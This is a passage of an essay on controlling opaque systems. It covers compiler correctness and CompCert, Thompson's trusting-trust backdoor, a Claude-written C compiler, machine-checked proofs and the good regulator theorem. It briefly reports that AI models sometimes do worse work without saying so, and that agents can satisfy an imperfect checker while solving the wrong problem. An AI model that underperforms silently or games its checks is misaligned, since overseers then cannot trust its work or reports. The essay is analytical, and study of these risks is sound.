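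*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes a test generator that AI agents wrote and whose code Lebar did not look at. In three days he had 40 programs that NVIDIA's compiler for its graphics chips got wrong, and a week later he had about 80. He then had agents read LLVM's source code. They reported a plausible bug every four minutes in the part for AMD's graphics chips and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors, at a cost of more than $10,000 in a few hours. Some of these reports were mistaken, and the bugs were less serious on average. But in one of them, LLVM splits a write to memory that must happen all at once into two. Lebar estimates that this would do no harm 99% of the time and corrupt data the rest, so the fault would be very hard to notice.

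Programmers can get work done with these compilers because ordinary programs rarely run into the bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Between July 2024 and September 2026, LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations that could plausibly affect programs written in Rust. The researchers compiled each of 13 existing programs with faulty and repaired versions of the compiler, one known bug at a time. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the two versions produced byte-for-byte identical files. In the other 105, either the code was the same or the two programs agreed on every input the researchers tried.

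That evidence concerns bugs triggered by accident. Tan and colleagues also showed that someone who knows of a compiler bug can deliberately trigger it with innocent-looking code.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) makes a similar judgment about its own tool, which verifies C programs. An error in the compiler Clang could invalidate the tool's results. The developers accept this risk because many people have tested Clang and because their programs use only a well-understood part of C. This seems reasonable, and they trust the compiler under specific operating conditions, namely for the kind of code they give it.

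### CompCert and what a proof leaves out

For some software, even rare compiler errors are unacceptable. CompCert is a C compiler for critical systems, and its developers have proved most of it correct. According to CompCert's manual, they proved that whenever the compiler turns a source program $S$ into a compiled program $C$ without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of $C$ "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors of $S$". Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether and how it ends. "Improves on" allows for a compiled program that avoids an error in the source.

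The verified part of the compiler has 15 passes, each with its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. Each proof builds up from the parts of a program to the whole. For example, to show that the compiler handles `a + b` correctly, the researchers assume that it handles `a` and `b` correctly and then reason about the addition. The full proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper, so a computer checks it.

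A user of CompCert doesn't need to read the machine code or the proof. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that safety properties proved about the source code also hold for the compiled code.

Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert. They found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which nobody had verified, and two more caused by an incomplete description of a processor's instructions. They found none of the optimisation bugs they had seen in every other compiler. By early 2011, they had run Csmith for about six years of processor time without finding wrong code from the version then in development. Monniaux and Boulmé later reviewed the known problems in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions.

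About 10% of the compiler's algorithms remain unverified. Some of the unverified stages, such as preprocessing the source text, have no mathematical specification, so nobody can state what a proof would have to show.

Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, a program turns it into C, and a separate checker compares the C with the diagram before CompCert compiles it. The checker shares no code with the program it checks, so that they are less likely to contain the same mistake. A faithful translation would still preserve any mistake in the diagram, and Berard and Kreckel (2026) insist in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* that this process will never replace validation of the whole system.

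They also had a reason to look at the machine code, because CompCert's theorem doesn't cover running time or memory use. When Berard and Kreckel examined the compiled code, they found that it copied signals inefficiently. They worked out why, then changed the compiler and the order of the diagram's signals in the C code, which made the routines that copy input signals nearly twice as fast on average. Programmers can safely leave machine code unread for the properties that the definition covers, but they have to check any other property by measuring it or reading the code.

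### The missing number 11

A programmer who reads every line of a program's source code still hasn't read the machine code that runs. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix (and not the Thompson who evolved the tone circuit), showed how much the two can differ in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

His harmless example concerns special characters. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and Thompson supposed that someone wanted to add `\v` for a vertical tab. The compiler is written in C, so the programmer edits its source to record that `\v` stands for character number 11, then compiles it with the old compiler. The new compiler can handle `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` itself. After that, the number 11 appears nowhere in the source, yet each compiler passes it on to the next one it compiles. Thompson called this as close to a "learning"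 program as he had seen.

Someone could hide unwanted behaviour in the same way, and Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of the source protects people from untrusted code. He thought it might matter more to trust the people who wrote it. Checking the source can also fail when nobody intends harm, because a compiler bug can mistranslate a correct program that reviewers have approved.

Thompson's lecture is a problem for anyone who thinks that reading the source amounts to knowing the mechanism. Reading the source lets a programmer predict very well what a program will do, but only if the compiler and everything beneath it work correctly. The lecture doesn't justify reading nothing, however. Thompson's hidden behaviour is dangerous precisely because the mechanism doesn't match its description, and someone who has only a mechanism they can't explain has no description to compare it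 with.

### Where the comparison fails

A programmer who ignores the machine code can still understand the program through its source code, which describes the same behaviour in a language people can read. Somebody wrote that source code for reasons they can usually give, and the compiler preserves their decisions when it translates the code. Mitchell had no equivalent source for Robby's 243 digits. She had a scoring rule, which ranks strategies but leaves the genetic algorithm to determine what Robby does on a given square.

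The difference matters most in edge cases. C's undefined behaviours are listed, so a careful programmer can avoid them. Nobody gave Mitchell a list of the 115 situations in which Robby's numbers meant nothing, but she could have worked it out from the layout of the grid. There was no complete list to work out for the tone circuit.

Compilers also differ from the tone circuit in how they can be repaired. When Csmith finds a miscompilation, people cut the test program down to a few lines, and a developer who knows what each compiler pass should do can find the one that went wrong. LLVM's developers usually managed this within a week. Nobody had specified what each cell of the tone circuit should do, so a fault there could not be traced in the same way.

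The analogy therefore supports the claim that people can control a system without reading its lowest level if they have a dependable description of it at a higher level. It doesn't show that they can control the system without that description.

### Can tests serve as the definition?

Defenders of opaque systems reply that the definition of C only specifies which outputs are right, and that a test suite or a written instruction can do that too. An AI-written compiler has provided a test of this claim.

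In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a C compiler from scratch for about $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system. According to *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), Anthropic reported that it passed 99% of a standard collection of difficult GCC tests. But Regehr (2026) cites a report that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs, so the fixed tests had made it look much better than it was.

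Regehr tested how far it was from correct. He ran random tests until one failed, shrank the failing program to a few lines, and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix, with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 programs from YARPGen, a newer generator from his group, found nothing wrong, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. Regehr doesn't know whether the repairs are good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and says he doesn't want to understand the code.

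He corrected an opaque program without understanding it, which is a success for the defenders, but he needed more than a large set of tests. Csmith can generate new programs indefinitely. The C standard defines one correct result for each, and GCC and LLVM can supply it. People had spent decades developing that standard and those compilers. Carlini relied on something similar, and warned that the program checking the work must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem" (quoted in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*).

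By the formula for clean trials, 200,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about one in 67,000, but only for programs like the ones Csmith writes. As of 2011, Csmith did not produce text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves. It also produces only valid programs, so it can't show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code found that Claude's compiler misses many errors that the standard requires it to report, and calls this unsurprising for a model that learned from code that compiles. Regehr adds that the compiler doesn't really optimise. *You Can't Trust The Damn Things*, a summary of a later post by Regehr, suggests that Claude would have done much better if the tests had also measured the quality of the output.

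In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr concludes that people can't trust a language model wherever it has the option of doing something poorly. His remedy is to add automatic checks until few such options remain. A complete set of checks would define correct behavior, as the 65,536 strings did for Hillis's network. An incomplete set can come close if the right answer is available for any new case and the new cases resemble the ones people will meet. But *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* points out that a test suite checks the outputs for only a finite number of inputs. The tests leave the system's behavior on other inputs as unconstrained as Robby's was in a corridor.

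Written instructions can do better than tests here, because a single sentence can cover unlimited cases, as it did for sorting. The C standard is written in English, so a definition can in principle be in plain language. But defining C took a long document, and CompCert's makers still had to restate the relevant parts in mathematics before they could prove anything. An instruction can serve as a definition when competent readers would agree on whether any given output complies. "Keep the patient healthy" does not qualify, because two good doctors can disagree about the same treatment.

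## Code written by AI that nobody has read: the comparison with hiring a programmer

Most people commission software by describing what they want in plain language. Suppose the owner of a small hotel hires a programmer to build a booking system. She never reads the code, and she knows even less about the programmer's brain. But if the system does what she asked for, and the programmer changes it when she wants something else, people will say that she controls the project. Many people now give similar instructions to a language model and don't read the code it writes. If the hotel owner controls her project, they seem to control theirs too.

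### What the hotel owner relies on

The owner can ask the programmer questions, so she doesn't need a theory of the programmer's brain. If she asks what happens when two guests try to book the last room at the same moment, a good programmer can explain it in words she can judge. The answer gives her some understanding of the mechanism, in small pieces and where she needs it.

She also relies on assumptions that she and the programmer share. She doesn't specify that the system mustn't cancel Tuesday's bookings to make room for a party that pays more, but any programmer who has stayed in a hotel knows that it shouldn't. She knows from the programmer's reputation how earlier projects turned out, and a contract gives the programmer a reason to do this one properly.

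Even with a good reputation and a signed contract, a programmer who didn't understand the booking system could only guess when asked about the last room. So the owner's control depends on someone understanding the code, though that person doesn't have to be her.

A language model offers some of the same support. It can answer questions about its code, and it has picked up many human assumptions from its training text. Popular models also have far more customers than any programmer, although each new model has to build its own reputation. But nobody can hold a model to a contract, and its answers help only if they are correct and candid. They may not be, since models sometimes do worse work without saying so.

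### Two weeks without a programmer

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and directing some of the work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin mentions that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. That figure doesn't measure how much of the resulting code people read.

Some experienced programmers openly use code they haven't read. Regehr repaired an AI-written compiler that he didn't want to understand, and Lebar found compiler bugs with a test generator whose code he hadn't looked at. Both could check the results without reading the code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Given such a proof, he would prefer the AI's code to handcrafted code "with all its artisanal bugs".

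In early 2026, Claude agents built the compiler that Regehr later repaired. Carlini describes in detail how he directed them. He put each of the 16 agents in a loop that started a new session whenever the agent finished a task, and they completed nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks. No agent was in charge. Each one picked what looked like the next obvious problem and claimed it by writing a small file, so that the others wouldn't pick it too. A new session had no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes for later sessions.

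Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. When the 16 agents first tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He then wrote a program that compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agents could hand more files to GCC until they found the ones causing the failure, and each agent could work on a different bug. This method located faults without anyone needing to know how the compiler worked, but it was possible only because GCC could compile any of the files in place of Claude's compiler.

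Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked, even after Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests. He tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining defects but only partly succeeded. For example, Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code for the old 16-bit mode in which a PC starts up, and the compiler's version came to more than 60. The compiler therefore calls GCC for this stage, which Carlini describes as cheating. The machine code it produces is also less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

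Carlini once worked in penetration testing, breaking into companies' products to find their weaknesses. He writes that the experiment left him uneasy, and that it is a real concern when programmers deploy software they have never personally verified.

### The theory in the programmers' heads

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) offers an explanation for repairs that break things. Naur argues that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, which he calls their theory of the program, and that the code is secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, why it is that way, and how best to change the program when the world changes.

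His main example is also a compiler. Group A wrote one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the full program text, the documentation and much written discussion of the design, but in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored what the structure could already do and would have destroyed its simplicity. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

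A change can do this kind of damage and still give the right output, so testing the output won't reveal it. Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program may keep producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. The owner still gets the wanted behaviour but has lost much of the ability to correct it.

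By this definition, Claude's compiler may never have been alive. Its agents started every session with only the code and the notes, without the previous session's understanding, which is even less than group B had. Naur would have expected broken features to accumulate as they did, but this is not strong evidence for his view. Large programs written by people also break when someone changes them, and the model may have reached the limit of its ability. Carlini thought it was close to that limit.

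Naur's evidence is also thin. He describes two cases, from his own experience or that of people he knew, without measurements. In the other case, the programmers who installed a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories had worked on it for years. They easily fixed problems that customers' programmers couldn't solve with the documentation.

Naur's strongest claim is that nobody can recover the theory of a program from its documentation alone. He argues that changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that nobody can reduce this to rules, just as nobody can for recognising a face or a tune. He concludes that the theory is bound to human beings. But today's learned systems recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written the rules, so his argument doesn't show that only people can have a theory of a program.

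Newer evidence also suggests that a reader can recover part of a program's design from its code. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, reviewed the code of Claude's compiler and found it "a competent textbook implementation". Lattner could recognize the kind of design without having met anyone who designed it, presumably because it was familiar.

Models can do some of this too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 old bugs in four programs for databases, images and compression. All were logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. These rules, called invariants, are often unwritten and depend on the program's purpose. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these finds probably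 came from memory, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five. So a model can sometimes work out what a program was meant to do from its code alone, which Naur thought impossible.

AI also makes it easier to follow Naur's advice about dead programs, which was to throw the old text away and let a new team solve the problem from scratch. Starting over is more attractive when a first version of a compiler costs $20,000. It resembles running a genetic algorithm again instead of repairing an evolved circuit by hand.

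### Whether anyone understood software before

Defenders of unread code can say that Naur describes an ideal that large systems never met. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* recounts a story by Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT. When a sociologist complained that fewer than 20% of Americans knew how their telephone worked, Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist knew. He doubted that anyone understood everything this might include: the vibrating diaphragm, echo suppression, long-distance routing, the satellites and the way rival companies share a network.

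Software has just as many layers. Brendan Gregg, who worked at Netflix, used to ask job candidates deeper and deeper questions about their own speciality until they ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit they didn't know.

Simon Wardley, whose warning about building things without understanding them had prompted the post, replied in the comments. He agreed that no individual understands the whole chain but said this had never been the problem. An executive who doesn't read code relies on managers who used to write it and on senior developers who review the work of junior ones, so someone in the chain still understands it. With AI-written code, Wardley argued, people also delegate the understanding to systems that can only generate plausible explanations of what they have already produced.

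Another reader gave an example of such a chain. In 1977 a team of computer scientists set out to write elegant software for the first all-digital telephone switch, but a century of telephone equipment had left too many special cases. The company lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day, programmers went to his office to ask how one old device would respond to a certain signal from another, and George thought about it or looked in his binders.

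Wardley is right that having nobody who understands the whole system differs from having no George. Even when nobody understands the whole, someone may still need to understand a particular part. But he goes too far in saying that models can only produce plausible explanations, because the bug test counted a bug only if the model supplied an input that triggered it. He also concedes that organisations often struggle to recover the understanding of old software. Old code and AI-written code therefore differ in degree, depending on how hard it is for someone to work out what a part does when it fails.

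Engineers sometimes reasonably choose not to find out why a system failed. nelhage, who had argued that computers can be understood, wrote a sequel about systems where trying to understand everything was a mistake. When a database crashed at the payments company Stripe and took other services down with it, he was tempted to look for the cause, and often spent a long time without finding it. It was usually better to ask why the other services had waited for the crashed database instead of trying another one. Once they stopped waiting, a crash mattered much less and the engineers could just replace the machine. For programs too tangled to reason about, he suggests finding the comment "this can never happen" and adding a line that reports if it does.

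This is good predictive control, but it relies on having spare databases and being able to survive each failure. The engineers also had to understand how the services depended on one another, though they didn't need to know what went wrong inside one of them.

Likewise, a programmer can use a library, a ready-made collection of code, without any theory of it. Embedded Artistry's *Programming as Theory Building* makes this point against Naur, and explains that this is possible because the programmer does not maintain the library. Someone else must maintain it, or the hotel's booking system will depend on a dead program.

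### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

A better argument for leaving code unread is that a proof can replace reading it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass automatically generated inputs to one part of a library, called an entry point, to see whether any of them makes it crash. Fuzzing can run millions of inputs but never all of them. The researchers turned the expectation behind each test into a claim that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes'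 *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks.

Claude wrote the proofs in a formal language, and the small core of a program called Rocq checked every step. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Reading them at one line a second, without sleeping, would take almost six years. Nobody has to read them because, as Kleppmann explains, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

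If a program can crash, no proof that it can't will pass the check, so trying to write the proof also exposes bugs. Claude found hundreds this way. Years of fuzzing had missed them, and one bug in an image decoder shows why. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that triggering it took an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and proved that the repaired code can't crash, so the proofs don't protect anyone who still runs the old version.

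The guarantee has other limits. The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faults that arise when a program loads other code as it runs or when the hardware misbehaves. They do cover compiler errors, since Claude worked on the machine code the compiler produced. But most PCs and phones use other kinds of processor, so their users run different machine code made from the same source and have to trust the compiler that produced it.

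The property's largest omission is that it doesn't require the libraries to work correctly. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it.

OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the decompression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matched a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers still had to check whether that account was right, so they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

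The cost of verification is falling quickly. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for less than $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months.

### Someone has to choose what to prove

Easily produced proofs don't settle whether people can rely on software nobody has read, because software differs from mathematics in what there is to prove. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with Claude, is 17 million lines long. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who accepts that the conjecture is solved but, asked whether he understands why it is true, answers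 "Not yet". He can still rely on the result because the statement is short and mathematicians have known what it means for more than 150 years. Software has no such established statements. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use it.

A true theorem can also promise less than it seems to. kirancodes, in *log who watches the watchers*, examines a verified compression library, for which one of the main theorems is, in effect,

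$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte. This looks like everything a user could want. But if both functions simply returned their input unchanged, the equation would still hold, and no file would get any smaller. It also applies only to files that this library compressed. A user who opens a file from a stranger needs a different theorem, such as the one about never crashing.

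The risk grows when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of systems that translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. One system received the deliberately false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is $5 \times 9 = 45$. Its translation specified that $x$ is a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would accept the proof, and only a reader who noticed the restriction on $x$ would object.

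Models also make mistakes when they describe existing programs. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to what Etcd does. Leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% on form but only about 46% on matching the real code. The 123-library project largely avoided both dangers because it took its properties from existing tests and proved them about the machine code itself.

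Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a system for proving which language model wrote a given reply. It exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that all three agree, and someone has to check the formal statements by hand. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security.

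Knowing which property a program should have helps a lot in finding bugs, even before anyone proves that the program has it. In the test with 21 old bugs, when Claude Mythos 5 had to infer the rule each program was supposed to follow, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by attempting informal proofs. When the researchers told it the rules, it found 20 by reviewing the code and all 21 by attempting informal proofs.

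The hotel owner could supply such a rule: no room should have two bookings for the same night. A model could prove that her system follows this rule without her reading any of the code. But a system that refused every booking would also satisfy it, so she would have to add that a guest who asks for a free room gets it. If a wedding party then wants to hold ten rooms without paying until June, she has to decide whether those rooms are free. A proof checker would accept either answer, but Naur's programmer would have asked her about this, because knowing how the program relates to the hotel was part of the theory.

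## Drivers, thermostats and pilots: how much knowledge does steering need?

The hotel owner can ignore her code as long as somebody else understands it, much as a driver leaves the engine to a mechanic. In 2012 two people who worked with data argued about whether users of machine learning can also leave the understanding to someone else.

In Shape of Code's *Success does not require understanding* (2012), Derek Jones describes a weekend contest in London. The organisers supplied ratings that 48,645 anonymous people had given to 50 music artists, and contestants had to predict other ratings. Jones usually tried to find out what was going on so that he could control and improve things, and he thought people who used machine learning were clueless or lazy. He began with a simple model for each artist, based on the listener's age and gender. It scored just over 21 (lower was better) and put him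 in about 70th place. He then spent most of his time on an approach that required him to understand the listeners. The leaders, who scored 13 or 14, used approaches that did not require this. The London winner described his method as a "brute force random forest", which combines the guesses of many automatically built decision trees. A senior executive from EMI, the record company that supplied the data, told Jones he didn't mind getting answers without explanations.

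Lukas Vermeer, a machine-learning specialist, replied that success requires understanding the problem and the available techniques, but not how a particular solution works. He gave the example of his car, which gets him from A to B even though he has very little idea how the engine works. His mechanic knows how engines work in general, but cannot know the exact internal state of this one as it goes down the highway at 100 miles per hour.

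### Who is the mechanic?

Vermeer's analogy conflates two kinds of ignorance. The driver doesn't know how the engine works, while the mechanic does and lacks only its state at a given moment, such as the position of each piston. By contrast, an engineer can read a neural network's complete state at any moment but usually doesn't know how the network works.

An engineer who trains a network knows the training procedure better than the network itself, and so is not its mechanic in Vermeer's sense. Knowing the procedure is useful, because the engineer can use it to train another network, and Samuel and Hillis both improved their results by changing the procedure that produced them. But a mechanic can also hear a rattle and judge whether the car will get home. Nanda and colleagues could do something similar for the small network that does clock arithmetic after they had analyzed its inner workings,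 but no one can do this for most learned systems.

Drivers also depend on the car's designers, who had to know a good deal about cars to make the steering so regular that one rule, turn the wheel left to go left, is nearly all a driver needs. The rule fails on ice. When the car goes straight on, a driver who knows only the rule may turn the wheel further, but one who knows that steering depends on the tyres' grip has a reason to slow down first.

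Jones made a related point in the comments on his post, using the example of engineers who want to predict how air flows over a wing. They could train a model on measurements, but they also have the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. They can use the equations to work out what to measure, whereas with machine learning they can only learn about the measurements they happen to have fed in. Ashby's pendulum had the same problem. Jones accepted that nobody has such equations for musical taste, and that companies have to use something else until psychologists find them.

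### A controller with one number in it

A controller can get by on very little knowledge. Take a device that heats or cools a room. Its setting is $u$, positive for heating and negative for cooling, and the room's temperature is

$$y = gu + d.$$

Here $d$ is the temperature with the device off, and $g$ is the number of degrees that one unit of the setting adds. The controller has neither number. It has a target temperature $r$ and a fixed number $k$, and at each step it measures the room and adds $k(r-y)$ to the setting. If the error $r-y$ is $e$, the next error is

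$$r - g(u + ke) - d = (1-kg)\,e,$$

so every step multiplies the error by $1-kg$. Suppose the target is 20 degrees, the room starts at 10 with the device off, and $k$ is 0.5. The temperature then depends on $g$ as follows:

| Step | $g = 1$ | $g = 5$ | $g = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 35 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.75 | −13.75 |

With $g = 1$, the error halves with each correction. With $g = 5$, the device is so powerful that every correction overshoots by more than the last. With $g = -1$, the device is wired backwards, and every correction makes the room colder.

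The error shrinks whenever $kg$ is between 0 and 2, which here means any $g$ between 0 and 4. Whoever chooses $k$ therefore has to know the direction of the effect and roughly how large it can be. They don't have to know whether the device burns gas or pumps in heat from outside, or what will disturb the room. If somebody opens a window and $d$ drops by eight degrees, the controller starts with an error of eight and halves it at each step, even though its rule includes nothing about windows.

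Timing also matters, because if each reading arrives one step late, the errors die away only when $kg$ is between 0 and 1. For a device with $g = 3$, $1-kg$ is −0.5, so the temperature settles when readings are fresh but swings more and more widely when they are late.

This is predictive control in its purest form. Conant and Ashby, in their 1970 paper, call it error-controlled regulation, and its drawback is that the regulator does nothing until an error has appeared. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, nerves in the skin detect it and the body produces heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby consider this second method better because in principle it can leave no error. But it works only if something in the cow already connects cold skin with the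 right amount of heat. Preventing the first error therefore takes more knowledge than correcting it, which matters because in some systems the first error kills people.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper makes a much stronger claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people dispute whether it shows this. If it does, anyone who wants to control an opaque system would apparently need a model of it, which would count against the view that prediction is enough.

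The proof concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each one, and an outcome that depends on both. For a room, the states might be cold, mild and hot weather, and the responses heating, nothing and cooling. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and higher the more the outcomes vary. The best regulator is the one with the lowest entropy.

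Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes heats the room and sometimes does nothing, producing two different temperatures. One of these temperatures is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the cold-day response that produces it, the outcomes would vary less, so the original regulator was not the best possible. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome from each state. It might still have two responses that lead to the same outcome, but it can drop one without changing the outcome. It then has a fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

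John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thinks that what the good regulator theorem calls a model is nothing like what people usually mean by one. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he wrote that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a piece of mathematics. The proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model, however complicated the system is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that even a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count. The theorem's measure of success is also odd, because it is low entropy in the outcome, and a device that keeps a room at exactly five degrees all year achieves zero entropy.

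Conant and Ashby conceded that a regulator could be just as successful without being a model, though it would be unnecessarily complex. They also noted that "model" can be defined in so many ways that almost any claim could be made true by choosing the right definition, but they thought their own choice was still worth stating. Their theorem probably doesn't show that a controller has to contain anything like a miniature of what it controls.

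A related result in control theory is the internal model principle, usually stated as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this "one of those sentences where every word needs a footnote". The room controller shows how simple such a model can be. Once the temperature has settled, the setting $u$ equals $(r-d)/g$, so this one stored number reflects the conditions outside. That is enough when those conditions are constant. If $d$ falls by one degree at every step, the room from the $g = 1$ column stays two degrees too cold while the fall continues, because nothing in the controller represents a trend.

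### When a controller does need a model

Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator must contain a model in a fuller sense. For example, a navigator sees the stars at dusk, sails under cloud, and is ordered during the night to make for some port. If the order is always for the same port, the navigator only has to remember a heading, but if it could be for any port, the navigator has to remember where the ship is and how uncertain that position is, since any detail might matter for some order.

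Wentworth proves a general version of this. The regulator receives information, stores some of it, and is later given one of many possible tasks. It must perform the task as well as possible while storing as little as possible. Suppose the tasks are varied enough that whenever two pieces of information imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best action differs in at least one task. Then what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the full set of those probabilities. The result doesn't apply to a thermostat because it has only one task.

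*General agents contain world models* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can carry out long sequences of instructions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to it. Richens and colleagues ask whether an agent built that way could still be general. In their agent's world, each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They call a good estimate of these probabilities a world model.

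They show how to infer such a model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens with an unknown probability $P$. Its owner lets it choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then have the door open on at most three of the next ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open on more than three. A robot that is good at achieving goals will press the button for the likelier result. The owner repeats the choice with other numbers in place of three. If the robot chooses blue for every number up to two and red from three onwards, $P$ is about 0.3.

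For an agent that can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and whose chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the estimate is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.3$, goals of 101 steps and an agent half as successful as the best one, the error is at most about 0.09. So even a mediocre agent must have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue goals this long. An agent that aims only at the next step can choose perfectly without a world model, and nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

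The theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The estimates are less precise for agents that randomise, however. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

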